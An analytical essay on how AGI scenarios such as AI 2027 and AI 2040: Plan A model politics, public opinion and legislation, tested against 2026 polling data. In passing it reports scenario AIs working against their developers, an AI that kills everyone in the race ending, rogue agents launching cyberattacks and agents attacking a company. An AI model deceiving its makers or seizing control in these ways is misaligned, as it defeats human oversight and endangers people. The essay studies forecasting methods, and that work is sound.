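# How narrative AGI scenarios depict political backlash: public opinion, legislation and government takeover

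## What is a narrative AGI scenario, and where does politics enter it?

A narrative AGI scenario is a dated story, told month by month or year by year, of one possible future in which AI reaches or passes human ability. It is meant either as a forecast or as a way to test a policy. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at it. The characters are AI companies, spies, presidents, legislators and voters. Voters and governments can slow AI development, speed it up or take it over, so anyone who predicts a date for superintelligence is also guessing, at least implicitly, which of these they will do.

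Politics doesn't enter most AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on trends in computing power, and scenarios. The most recent large survey it cites gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An answer of 2047 doesn't show whether the respondent allowed for an international moratorium or never thought of one. Statistical timeline models have a similar gap. They extend trends in chips, investment and training runs from years when politics did not seriously slow AI development, which implicitly assumes that it won't in future.

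A policy proposal does discuss government, though usually as the audience for its recommendations. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, complains that most plans for handling advanced AI are abstract enough to fit many futures, which makes them hard to judge because nobody has worked through the trade-offs in even one. He and his colleagues propose "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds and noting where you get stuck. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasters ask how the dates of events would change under different choices, because an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given decision would change that chance.

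Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, and a real scenario has far more than ten steps. A forecaster can sensibly claim at most that a scenario is the modal path, meaning that it is more likely than any other single course of events, though it may still be improbable. Some writers don't make even that claim. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, for example, has five storylines, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how few actors control it, and each storyline has two endings.

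### Three scenarios

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, appeared in June 2024. It is the least story-like of the three works and consists mostly of argument with dates attached. In the chapter on government, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, he thinks, "some form of government AGI project" will exist, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location. He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", but he also argues that the government project is the only sane option, and Larsen classes the work as a proposal rather than a forecast.

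*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text to make it readable. The team writes, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that version and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations). The story splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain's managers and the government must decide whether to stop using an AI that may be working against them. In one ending they keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other they slow down, and a small committee ends up in control of superintelligence.

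The year in the title of AI 2027 was its forecasters' modal year, and their medians were later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers do was 2030. The two are consistent because a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, since up to then it can mostly extrapolate straight-line trends. Before 2027 the domestic politics amounts to little more than some defence contracting and a 10,000-person protest in Washington, so nearly all of the political story falls in the less well-grounded part of the forecast.

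The third work is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released on 9 July 2026. Its six authors, four of whom had also worked on *AI 2027*, call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, AI companies in many countries then advance slowly and in public view, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The authors recommend the plan but don't expect it to be adopted. They do present the effects of adoption as predictions, so those effects can be tested for accuracy even though adoption itself, the largest political event in the story, cannot.

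### From a capability gain to a change of speed

Politics can enter these stories through a chain of causes. An AI system gains an ability, and officials and the public learn about all of it, part of it or none of it. Opinion shifts, and some institution acts. That action changes the pace of AI development, and therefore when the next gain comes.

In *AI 2027*, much depends on who learns what, and when. OpenBrain keeps its early-2027 model, Agent-2, inside a silo of about 200 of its own researchers and 50 government officials, which a number of Chinese spies have also penetrated. Cabinet members are therefore already discussing nationalisation in February. The public gets a product of comparable power only in July, and learns in October, from a leaked memo, how far the secret systems have advanced. Government action can also affect the flow of information. In May, new security-clearance rules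 push out employees with AI safety sympathies because of fears that they might become whistleblowers.

Voters play little part in the chain of events Aschenbrenner describes. The state acts once a consensus forms among "the leading scientists and executives and government officials".

Political responses in these scenarios can speed up AI development as well as slow it down. In *The Project*, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power while the leading labs merge, all to speed up the work. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a contingency plan under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The plan would give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres and raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Government action clearly slows the whole field only in *Plan A*. In *23 low-regret recommendations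 for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a backlash could produce broad bans on new data centres, which would be a clumsier way to slow the field.

This last link matters even to a reader who cares only about dates. According to AI Futures Project's launch post for *Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without "decisive action" by the American and Chinese governments, so politics alone accounts for a ten-year difference. The gap between the modal year of *AI 2027* and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder is three years. On these numbers, disagreeing with the scenarios about governments could change a reader's dates more than disagreeing about coding.

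A scenario in which politics fails to slow AI development also rests on an assumption. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, two months after the leak, which leaves little time for a Congress that has only just started issuing subpoenas. If the leak came in February instead, lawmakers would have ten months to respond to the same public anger. The scenario has to assume a date for the leak, because trends in computing power and benchmark scores can't predict it.

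The guess may even affect the outcome, since its readers can include people in power. Rodriguez and Cox count US Vice President Vance among the millions of readers of *AI 2027*. A commenter on the launch post of *Plan A* admired its detail and had only one serious complaint, that it should at least list the political assumptions it relies on.

### Endogenous responses

A political response is endogenous if an earlier event in the story, such as a capability gain, leads to it, and exogenous if the writer brings it in from outside. A rough check is whether the response would still make sense without the earlier event. The backlash of October 2027 in *AI 2027* is endogenous because it would have no trigger without the leaked memo.

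In the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, AI climbs from fifth to second on the president's list of priorities in February 2027, because officials have seen what Agent-2 can do in cyberwarfare. First place goes to an unrelated crisis, perhaps a war in the Middle East or an upheaval at home, which they mention in a footnote but don't specify. Kokotajlo explained the general approach on a Lawfare podcast, saying that AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". This is a substantial claim about politics, that AI would mostly displace the wars, recessions and ordinary elections that normally compete with technology for the attention of voters and presidents.

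People who don't write scenarios also reason this way. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election because the disruption will come sooner than most people think. He acknowledges that AI was a "total nonfactor" in 2024 and does not appear in the latest Gallup poll he consulted on voters' most important issues. In his forecast, the politics follows entirely from the disruption, so if the disruption came later, AI would become a leading issue later too.

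Deriving a reaction from an earlier event does not make that reaction likely, because the writer may have no evidence that people would react that way.

### What the authors offer in support

To judge a political step in a scenario, one has to look at the support given for it, which may be data, a historical case, an argument from the incentives of the people involved, or the results of an exercise in which players acted out the situation. If no support is given, the step is stipulated. These grades run very roughly from stronger to weaker, though a careful argument from incentives can be stronger than a loose analogy, and a step can have more than one kind of support.

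*AI 2027* depicts politicians, officials and journalists still underestimating the pace of AI in May 2027. A footnote cites two analyses of how badly most people, including experts, have judged that pace over the past decade, with the caveat that both are "still limited". This is decent evidence that people tend to underestimate AI progress. It is a further guess that officials would keep doing so after being briefed on an AI that codes better than the best engineers.

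Aschenbrenner uses Covid as a precedent. He recalls that hardly anyone in authority took it seriously in late February 2020, and that within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The example shows that the American government can go from denial to spending trillions in about a month, but not how often a visible threat gets no such response, because he chose one that got it.

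*Plan A* relies on an argument from incentives to explain why the Chinese government consents to the deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text but speaks only for himself, argues that Beijing shares the American fear that events are moving too fast and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The argument has the virtue of being easy to follow and easy to challenge. It works best for a government that behaves like a single person with settled aims, and less well if factions in Beijing want different things.

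Exercises are the hardest grade to award because *AI 2027* credits its 25 or so tabletop exercises as a group. They could in principle support any political step in the scenario, but up to the branch point the story never ties a particular decision by the president or Congress to what players did in a particular game.

In July 2027, 25 percent of people approve of OpenBrain, 60 percent disapprove and 15 percent are unsure, giving it a net approval (approval minus disapproval) of −35. By August its net approval is falling towards −40. This reaction arises from events within the scenario, since people see AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs. Neither figure comes with a poll, trend or comparison with a real company.

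Scenarios sometimes admit that a political detail is stipulated. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon pays OpenBrain through an "Other Transaction Authority" agreement, which bypasses much of the usual procurement procedure. *AI 2027* admits in a footnote to being "not at all confident" in this choice, which was made to have something concrete. Any contract would probably have done, although the White House later amends this one to set up its Oversight Committee, the joint body of officials and company managers that runs OpenBrain from October. Alexander acknowledges a much bigger stipulation when he writes that America in *Plan A* is wise and foresightful "by narrative fiat". Semafor's opinion column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the result to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

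In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) responds to what he sees as the weak economics of *Plan A* by proposing that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one key premise is plainly absurd. This rule seems far too harsh for a stipulated approval rating or type of contract, since most of the plot would survive a different one. It fits the wise American president much better, because without him there is no deal and no delay to 2040. *Plan A*'s authors can reply that they never predicted him.

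## How do scenario writers decide what voters and politicians will do?

Scenario writers mostly imagine the next step and write down what seems most likely. In the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said his team tried to depict what it thought most probable on the biggest questions, including how far the government gets involved. It filled in smaller details to keep the story concrete, knowing that each one was unlikely. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance. *AI 2027* doesn't include their individual comments, so readers can't tell whether any of them found its president or Congress believable.

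A story that follows the most likely event at every step ends up too calm. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so it never enters the story. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events, though he adds that each one would have given critics something improbable to point to. I expect this bias to matter more for politics than for computing power. Computing power grows fairly smoothly, while politics is often disrupted by wars, scandals and assassinations that are each unlikely.

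The team wrote the race ending first and considered it the more likely of the two. They then returned to the branch point, a 6–4 committee vote on whether to slow down, and wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises, this time aiming for a good outcome. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in a footnote that this was harder. Lifland recalled that for a while they tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) took longer than two or three months to solve, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that allowed this and seemed realistic.

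The politicians in the race ending do what the writers expected of them, while those in the slowdown ending do what a good outcome requires, within the limits of what the writers found believable. Kokotajlo had complained in an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), that most stories are written this way, backwards from a chosen ending. The failed attempt at a longer slowdown is weak evidence that a long pause would be politically difficult, since several people failing to imagine something doesn't show that it can't happen.

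### Five supplements, none on politics

The five research supplements to *AI 2027* cover timelines (when AI automates coding), takeoff (how quickly superintelligence follows), compute (the supply of chips and computing power), the goals AIs might acquire, and security against theft, but none is about politics.

According to Lifland, the team finished most of one supplement, the compute forecast, early and used it directly in the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained reasoning the team had already used, partly because moving the whole plot to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting. The work on AI goals is the most useful comparison for politics. The writers didn't know what goals an AI would end up with, so they listed several hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story. Lifland vaguely remembered its probability as 10 or 20 percent.

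A reader who disagrees about AI goals can therefore look up the alternatives and argue with the ranking. There is no similar list for the president, who might have nationalised OpenBrain in March, ignored it until the leak, or lost interest. The reasons for what he and Congress do appear only in the story and in short footnotes, so most political steps rest on the writers' judgement, with help from reviewers and games. That doesn't make those steps wrong, and there is no data on how presidents respond to superhuman programmers. But a politics supplement could have drawn on polls, the speed of past legislation and the record of earlier emergencies.

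Some scenario teams avoid the difficulty by leaving political decisions out. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced inside the British government, builds five narratives from different combinations of six uncertainties about AI. The narratives include no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test possible policies against them. CFG combined structured foresight tools with expert judgement and says its scenarios are not predictive. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defends this general approach, arguing that strategists should compare their options across several plausible futures because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions. The approach is sensible for an official choosing a policy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a backlash will happen.

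### What a tabletop exercise can show

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, its closest equivalent to an experiment on political behaviour. In a typical exercise, the organisers describe a starting situation, such as a company whose AI has just automated coding. They give each player a role with its own goals, such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, a company's chief executive or the AI itself. The players bargain and announce their moves for the next few months. A game master decides what those moves achieve and how far AI has advanced, and the next round starts from there. A full AI Futures game lasts six hours or more, and the game master often has to rule on unexpected strategies on the spot.

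The main benefit of role-playing a scenario is that somebody is looking after each role's interests. The person playing the Chinese leadership will usually remember an available move that a lone writer might forget.

The public is much harder to role-play than a president, because one player can't act as a whole electorate. Either the game master or a player given that job has to decide how voters react, so the resulting approval rating is one person's guess, much as it would be if the writer had made it up.

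The best-documented game of this type is Intelligence Rising, a strategic simulation described by Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025). Players represent states, chiefly the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosts the project. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators found that AI races were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile.

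Forty-three is a large number of games, but the lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running them, and the games share a design. A game designed around a race between two states and their companies will tend to produce races. The results are therefore better evidence of how people handle a race than of whether voters or legislators would allow one.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises include a narrower range of roles. Players form a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and recommend a response to a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe another exercise in the series, in which a mock National Security Advisor leads the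 discussion. Congress, the courts and voters are not represented on the committee, so these exercises can show what officials might advise but not whether the country would tolerate it.

One small exercise, the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, did test popular protest. It brought together 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement in Warsaw in September 2025. Mass mobilisation struggled because governments cracked down on it and worried more about unrest while war threatened. This resembles the public's weakness in *AI 2027*, but it was only one game, and someone in the room had to decide that the governments would crack down.

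Choosing players with political experience can make war games more realistic. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* points to five exercises that Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised about an authoritarian candidate winning the American presidency. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, and some had served in the first Trump administration. People who have worked for a president probably know better than AI researchers what he would do.

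Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Role-playing groups were right 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent, and people using unaided judgement 28 percent. This is a good reason to run games instead of only reasoning about incentives. A whole scenario is still less reliable than a single forecast, because at 64 percent per decision, and treating the decisions as independent, the chance of getting three in a row right is about 26 percent. Green's conflicts also involved a few parties facing a definite choice, so the results may not apply to forecasts of mass opinion.

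Expert review has a weaker record. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock scored the political and economic forecasts of 284 experts and found that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. The governance experts who read drafts of *AI 2027* could presumably say whether a contract or committee was legally possible, but Tetlock's result gives little reason to trust them, or anyone, to predict what a president would choose to do. There is also little evidence yet that AI forecasts are reliable, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

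### The equilibrium test

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, later set out a more explicit rule for deciding how people in a scenario should behave. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which describes the group's "scenario scrutiny" method of testing policies, tells writers to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. This is close to a Nash equilibrium in game theory. If a character passes up an obviously better move, the writer has to supply a reason, such as ignorance or a failure to coordinate.

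Writing a scenario exposes weaknesses in policy proposals. Somebody who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may discover, on trying to write the story, that they have no plan for achieving it. A liability law may turn out to miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind when OpenBrain begins to doubt that its AI is safe, and the threat of lawsuits would not help the company or the government decide how to respond.

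It also changed the team's own next scenario. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. This made the treaty more believable, but the story now also needed a government to fund verification well before the crisis that would make it popular.

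A reader of the post objected that the equilibrium criterion "goes out the window with people like Trump", citing his tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader suggested that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AGI, American policy might shift massively even though the two countries' incentives would barely change. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium and uses the criterion as a sanity check. Needing a major actor to behave against its incentives counts against a plan, unless the plan's author can argue that the actor will be irrational in the required way.

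I think the reply works for plans but is less satisfying for forecasts. Someone recommending a treaty can reasonably ask for one that doesn't depend on a leader's moods, but a forecaster has to predict those moods. Many incompatible stories can also pass the test, because a situation may have several equilibria and the test doesn't show which one will occur.

A voter's interests are even less informative, because a single vote almost never decides an election. They hardly constrain how she votes, let alone what she tells a pollster about OpenBrain. Another commenter noted that a scenario also needs someone in government with the authority to pause, verify or enforce, since everyone in the story might want a pause that nobody has the legal power to order.

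The project acknowledges further drawbacks. It is awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so a story presents uncertain and well-supported steps in the same tone. People also tend to rate an event as more likely once they can easily picture it, so writing a scenario can make the writer overconfident.

### The track record on politics

*What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted in August 2021, is the best evidence on whether the method works for politics. He used the same method as in *AI 2027*, writing a history of 2022 and then taking it as given when he wrote about 2023. The scenario's reputation comes mainly from what it got right about AI technology, and its political predictions were less accurate.

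Kokotajlo's clearest political success is predicting the chip war. In his story, the United States and China are fighting a "full-on chip battle" by 2024, with export controls and tariffs. The real controls arrived earlier than he predicted, in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes.

He also expected AI propaganda to surge from 2024, with political campaigns and the Russian government both using models trained to persuade. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "basically missed this", but added that the effect could be larger than it looks because the people running bot farms don't publish their results. His story also has the internet split by 2026 into territories with separate technology for the Western left and right, which didn't happen either.

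Kokotajlo attributes the second miss to his view of technology companies in 2021. Many seemed to him to lean left and to be using moderation to steer debate, and he assumed they would keep doing so with better AI until conservatives built their own systems. Instead, the companies mostly backed away from steering debate, some came to support Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo had extended a political trend that then reversed. He made his technical forecasts by asking what the obvious next step was for existing systems, but in politics there is often no obvious next step.

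The story also refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, which Trump won. In the story, by 2026 various countries have patchy, poorly enforced regulations against AI propaganda, and polarisation has left many Western governments gridlocked. These two claims are too vague to score, because a critic and an admirer could disagree about whether they came true. Of the four political claims definite enough to check, one came true, about two years early. Four is a tiny sample, and Kokotajlo never presented the story as a set of confident predictions, but this record gives no reason to extend his reputation for technical foresight to politics.

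*AI 2027* has had one round of grading so far, which doesn't test how well it predicts what voters and politicians will do. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compare 15 quantitative predictions with what happened. Seven concern compute, and the other results they discuss cover benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, revenue, company valuation and the speed-up of AI research. They also go through the text for 2025 passage by passage, but none of the passages they grade is about voters or legislation. In the closest one, OpenBrain reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests, and their comment deals only with hacking and bioweapons.

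The graders had almost no politics to assess in the 2025 chapters. The first major political event, China's decision to nationalise its AI research, comes in mid-2026, and the protest in Washington follows late that year. The AI Futures Project has started to collect forecasts about politics. A survey it launched in January 2026 asked people to predict public opinion as well as benchmark scores and revenues.

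In their grading of *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the quantitative measures moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They use that figure to shift the scenario's later dates, but election dates stay fixed. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 30 months before the leak and the committee vote it depicts in October 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, those 30 months become about 46, and the leak falls in February 2029, a few weeks after the inauguration of a new president.

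## Do polls support the public hostility that AI 2027 predicts?

*AI 2027* places the first outburst of public anger in late 2026, when AI has started to take some jobs and 10,000 people protest in Washington. This is almost a year before the leak, so readers can already compare part of the story with real events. OpenBrain's net approval is −35 when it releases a cheap AI worker in July 2027 (25 percent approve, 60 percent disapprove and 15 percent are unsure), and its net favourability is falling towards −40 by August. In October, after the leak, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

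Fear for jobs drives most of the hostility in *AI 2027*, and the leaked memo adds to it with reports of an AI that could help build bioweapons and may be out of control. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have tried for years to turn Americans against AI, also contribute. The economic damage is still modest, and people are mostly angry about what they expect to happen to them. According to a footnote, AI does 25 percent of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen only 1 percent in a year and remains within its historic range.

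AI 2027 cites no poll for any of these figures, and public opinion isn't among the trends it extrapolates. The figures are guesses, and some are closer to 2026 polls than others.

### The protest in Washington

The anti-AI protests that reporters counted in 2026 were far smaller than the 10,000-person protest in AI 2027. More than 300 people marched through London in February, and hundreds did so again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September, while Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens" that day. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November, according to the AFP report in Enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI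 Race»*. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities worldwide.

The real marchers mainly feared human extinction and wanted a pause in development or a treaty between the United States and China. The marchers in the scenario fear for their jobs, a worry that far more people share and that trade unions could organise around. Drawing a crowd of 10,000 usually takes an organisation with that many members, and small campaigns about existential risk don't have that many.

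Timing may explain some of the gap. The scenario places the march in late 2026, about 20 months after its publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured AI progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch 20 months to about 31 and move the march to late 2027. This adjustment is fair if job losses cause the protest, since those depend on how good the AI is. However, the same adjustment could excuse almost any political prediction that is running late.

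### Hostility to AI and to its makers

Small protests are a poor guide to what people think about AI. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The critics also felt more strongly, with 17 percent choosing "extremely bad" and only 2 percent "extremely good". A third saw a high risk of human extinction, which would be more than 80 million adults, so hardly any of the people with this fear join marches about it.

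The same poll supports the scenario's choice of jobs as the main grievance. Some 65 percent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities in every party, age and income group. An even larger share, 73 percent, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, which in *AI 2027* worries officials rather than the public.

OpenBrain's approval rating is harder to check because it concerns a company, and people may feel differently about a chatbot and the firm that sells it. The October poll puts AI itself at a net −15, but almost everyone in it picked a side, whereas 15 percent of the scenario's public is unsure about OpenBrain. Excluding the unsure, OpenBrain's split is about 29 to 71, or a net of −41. On this rough comparison, OpenBrain in July 2027 is 26 points less popular than real AI was nine months earlier.

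The poll closest in form to AI 2027's prediction is reported in *Trump and AI* (2026), a sheet of results that doesn't name its pollster. The poll sampled 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of 4 points. It found that 19 percent approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent were not sure, for a net of −33. The net was +22 among Republicans and −82 among Democrats, which suggests that the answers largely reflect what people think of Trump. The result therefore doesn't confirm AI 2027's prediction, although it is close to the predicted −35.

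The 29 percent who were not sure may be more informative. Only 2 percent of the same sample had no opinion of Trump's performance as president, which suggests that many voters with firm views about him had not yet formed one about AI policy and could still become favorable or unfavorable. In the scenario, AI is already disrupting white-collar work, so fewer people would plausibly be undecided about the leading company.

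Party loyalty also makes the −35 harder to reach. In the ABC News poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of independents called AI bad for society, but Republicans leaned slightly the other way, with 51 percent calling it good and 47 percent bad. If the three groups are about equal in size and Republicans stay evenly split, Democrats and independents together would need a net of roughly −60 to bring the country to −41. It would be easier to get there if Republicans turned against AI too, but they are currently less worried. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, against 45 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats.

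A net approval of −35 is therefore a plausible guess for a company that is visibly replacing workers. The further fall, from −35 in July towards −40 in August, could be sampling error if each poll had 1,000 respondents. If *a* is the share who approve, *d* the share who disapprove and *n* the number of people in a simple random sample, the standard error of the net is √[(*a* + *d* − (*a* − *d*)²)/*n*]. With OpenBrain's figures and a sample of 1,000, this is about 2.7 points, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points for one poll and 7.5 for the change between two. The scenario also switches from approval to favourability between the two months, and pollsters usually ask about those separately.

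On the speed of AI development, American public opinion in 2026 already fits the scenario. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 8 October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". *Trump and AI* reports that 76 percent of likely voters put safety first, while 12 percent put innovation first. Neither question mentions a downside of slower development, such as higher prices or a Chinese lead, so the answers probably overstate how much people would give up for it. *AI 2027* describes the public as "already suspicious of AI" in October 2027, but these polls show that most Americans had reached that point a year earlier.

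The scenario largely misses public anger over data centres. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building new data centres in the United States, and more opposed having them in their own communities. In a separate poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72 percent opposed a local AI data centre. Concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year, according to the AP-NORC and University of Chicago poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

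In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world, and no voter complains about living near one before the story's branch point, even though a data centre is an easier target than an AI model. It has an address, its neighbours can see it, and a local official often has to approve it, while people who want to stop Agent-4 have no comparable official to contact.

### Hostility without salience

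These polls measure whether people are hostile to AI, not salience, which is how important they think the issue is compared with others. A voter may believe that AI is bad for society and still choose her candidate because of food prices, in which case a politician loses little by ignoring her views on AI. A scenario that treats every hostile poll as political pressure will show governments giving way far too early.

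*AI 2027* avoids this mistake, though it doesn't use either term. In August 2027 the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and then concentrates on the arms race. Voters' dislike is apparently not strong enough to make it stop. Public anger helps push the government into tighter control of OpenBrain only in October, when AI becomes a leading national concern.

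Surveys of the 2026 electorate show a similar gap. In an AP-NORC poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. AI legislation ranked about level with investigating the Trump administration and somewhat above ending military aid to Israel. AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, with a margin of error of 3.9 points, according to Fakti.bg's *Americans want Congress to cut spending and end war*.

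Four in ten is twice the scenario's 20 percent, but the questions are very different. AP-NORC respondents judged issues listed by the pollster and could call any number of them a high priority. The 20 percent in *AI 2027* name AI without being prompted. According to a footnote to the slowdown ending, the figure refers to Gallup's regular poll, which AI tops "for the first time".

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't offer a list of answers, and people can give more than one. For the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from the 1st to the 19th, with a margin of error of 4 points. AI has no category of its own, and the closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", shown here beside some of the most common answers and the war in the Middle East.

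| Percent naming it, 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government, poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Cost of living, inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Computers and technology | <1 | <1 | <1 | 1 | <1 | <1 | <1 |

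The technology category in Gallup's running *Most Important Problem* table was still at 1 percent or less in September, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Gallup may put some answers about AI in other categories, such as unemployment if the person mentions losing a job. The unemployment category never rose above 3 percent between January and July, so adding all of it would change little.

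If 20 percent of the July sample, or 240 people, had named AI, it would have ranked second, behind the government at 28 percent and ahead of immigration at 12. It would have ranked third if all the economic answers, which 28 percent of people mentioned, were counted as a single problem. Complaints about the government never fell below 26 percent between January and July, so 20 percent wouldn't have put AI first in any of those months.

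In AI 2027, AI reaches 20 percent and ranks first, which is possible only if fewer people complain about the government. That could happen if some of them started to blame AI for the same troubles, but they can name both in their answers. The story's leak also reveals that the government had known about a dangerous secret AI, which seems more likely to increase complaints about leadership than to reduce them. The easiest way to make the two claims consistent is to raise AI's share to about 30 percent, which would put it first in most months of 2026.

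The scenario's 20 percent for AI is less than a quarter of the 86 percent of Americans who named some economic problem in February 2009, during the financial crisis, though the 86 percent combines many separate answers. Immigration reached 20 percent in February 2026, second to the government. The war in the Middle East peaked at 8 percent in April, so AI would need two and a half times that share to match the scenario.

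The war with Iran also shows how much answers can differ between the two kinds of question. Only 3 percent named the war unprompted in July, but in October seven in ten voters wanted Congress to make ending it a high priority. People can care about an issue when asked about it and still not raise it themselves. Much the same applies to AI regulation, which four in ten wanted to be a high priority.

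A sudden jump in salience is plausible, since immigration's doubled from 10 to 20 percent in a single month. AI 2027 predicts a jump about twice as large, from almost nothing to 20 percent, but the cause is unusually dramatic. In one day, the public learns about an AI that can do most white-collar jobs and may be working against its makers. No poll can show how people would react to that news. The 20 percent figure is a reasonable guess, but it can't be tested because no such event has occurred.

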